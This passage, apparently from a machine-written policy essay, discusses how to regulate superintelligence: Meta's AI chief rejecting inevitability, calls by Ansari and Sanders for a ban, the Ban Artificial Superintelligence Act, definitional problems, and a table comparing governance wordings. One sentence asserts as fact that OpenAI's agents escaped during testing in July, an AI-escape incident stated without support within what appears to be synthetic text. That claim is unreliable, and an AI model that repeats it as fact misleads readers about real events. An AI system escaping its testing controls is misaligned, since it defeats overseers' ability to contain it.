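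His argument against inevitability matters more for policy than the mathematics. Wang, who runs one of the competing laboratories, rejects the usual excuse for joining the race, that "someone else will build it anyway". He did not draw the obvious conclusion that Meta should stop. When critics asked what he proposed, he answered that much of this had been said before, that "this path is not inevitable", and that Meta had delayed Muse and signed the accord. iProUP's *El jefe de IA de Meta advierte que la humanidad podría perder* (2026) reports that Meta had told the British Parliament in October about a framework with criteria for slowing, stopping or withholding its models. Those criteria matter more than the post if someone outside Meta can check whether the company follows them.

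Two members of Congress drew the conclusion that Wang had avoided. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence", and said this could not wait until 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, asked "the new Democratic majority", which had just won the midterm elections, to do the same and stop the construction of data centers. Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

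Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules are in place, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

Congress has used alarming language before. At a hearing in June 2025, described in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face". But Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed at the time that AGI should not be released until people knew it was safe, while the 2026 bill would forbid building the system at all. The difference matters because a rule about release offers no protection if a system escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

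A ban can specify an actor, an action and a penalty more easily than the other wordings can, but only if the law can define what is banned. The definition cannot depend on a system outperforming people in virtually every domain, because the ban would then apply only after someone had built the system. It has to use an earlier sign, such as the amount of computing power or the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and any such sign will catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. If Congress also adopted the executive order's present definition, a ban on "super intelligence" would apply even to systems that recommend films.

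An American ban would not bind China, and its supporters differ on how much that matters. Some people who want to restrain the companies also don't believe in the danger. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein responded to Wang that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the real threat is the people who control the technology. LeCun, who until recently worked at Meta, had written a week earlier that catastrophe scenarios were ridiculous and that superintelligent AI would work for people under safeguards. Sanders's demands give both kinds of critic something to consider, because a moratorium on data centers would also please voters who worry about electricity bills and don't follow the debate about AI risk. Such a coalition might pass a law, but it could also break up over the first exemption, since people who fear high electricity prices and people who fear extinction would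 accept very different compromises.

### The wordings side by side

Few of these texts state a moral premise, so the last column gives the one that best explains what each asks for.

| Wording | Document | Threshold for action | Binding force | Moral premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | None | None | Everyone's death would be among the worst possible outcomes |
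| Loss of control | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | Political promise to cooperate | AI should follow human intent |
| Loss of control | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Left to governments | None; it reviews the science | People should weigh the cost of acting too early against that of acting too late |
| Systemic risk | EU AI Act and code of practice | 10²⁵ training operations, then levels of risk that companies propose | Law with fines; the code itself is voluntary | Companies may impose some risk if they keep it acceptable |
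| Pace | Amodei's essay, 2026 | Progress that outruns safety and human control | Companies' own promises | Superintelligence is worth building, but not at any speed |
| National advantage | White House accord, 2026 | A fault in a company's own controls | Voluntary; "morally binding" | Developers' intentions are a good enough standard |
| National advantage | Executive order on "Super Intelligence", 2026 | None | Binds federal agencies' vocabulary | More capable AI is good for the country |
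| Shared danger | US–China dialogue, 2026 | A serious incident | Agreement to talk | Rivals have a common interest in human control |
| Prohibition | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Any attempt to build superintelligence | Bill before Congress | Nobody may gamble with everyone's future for a possible benefit |
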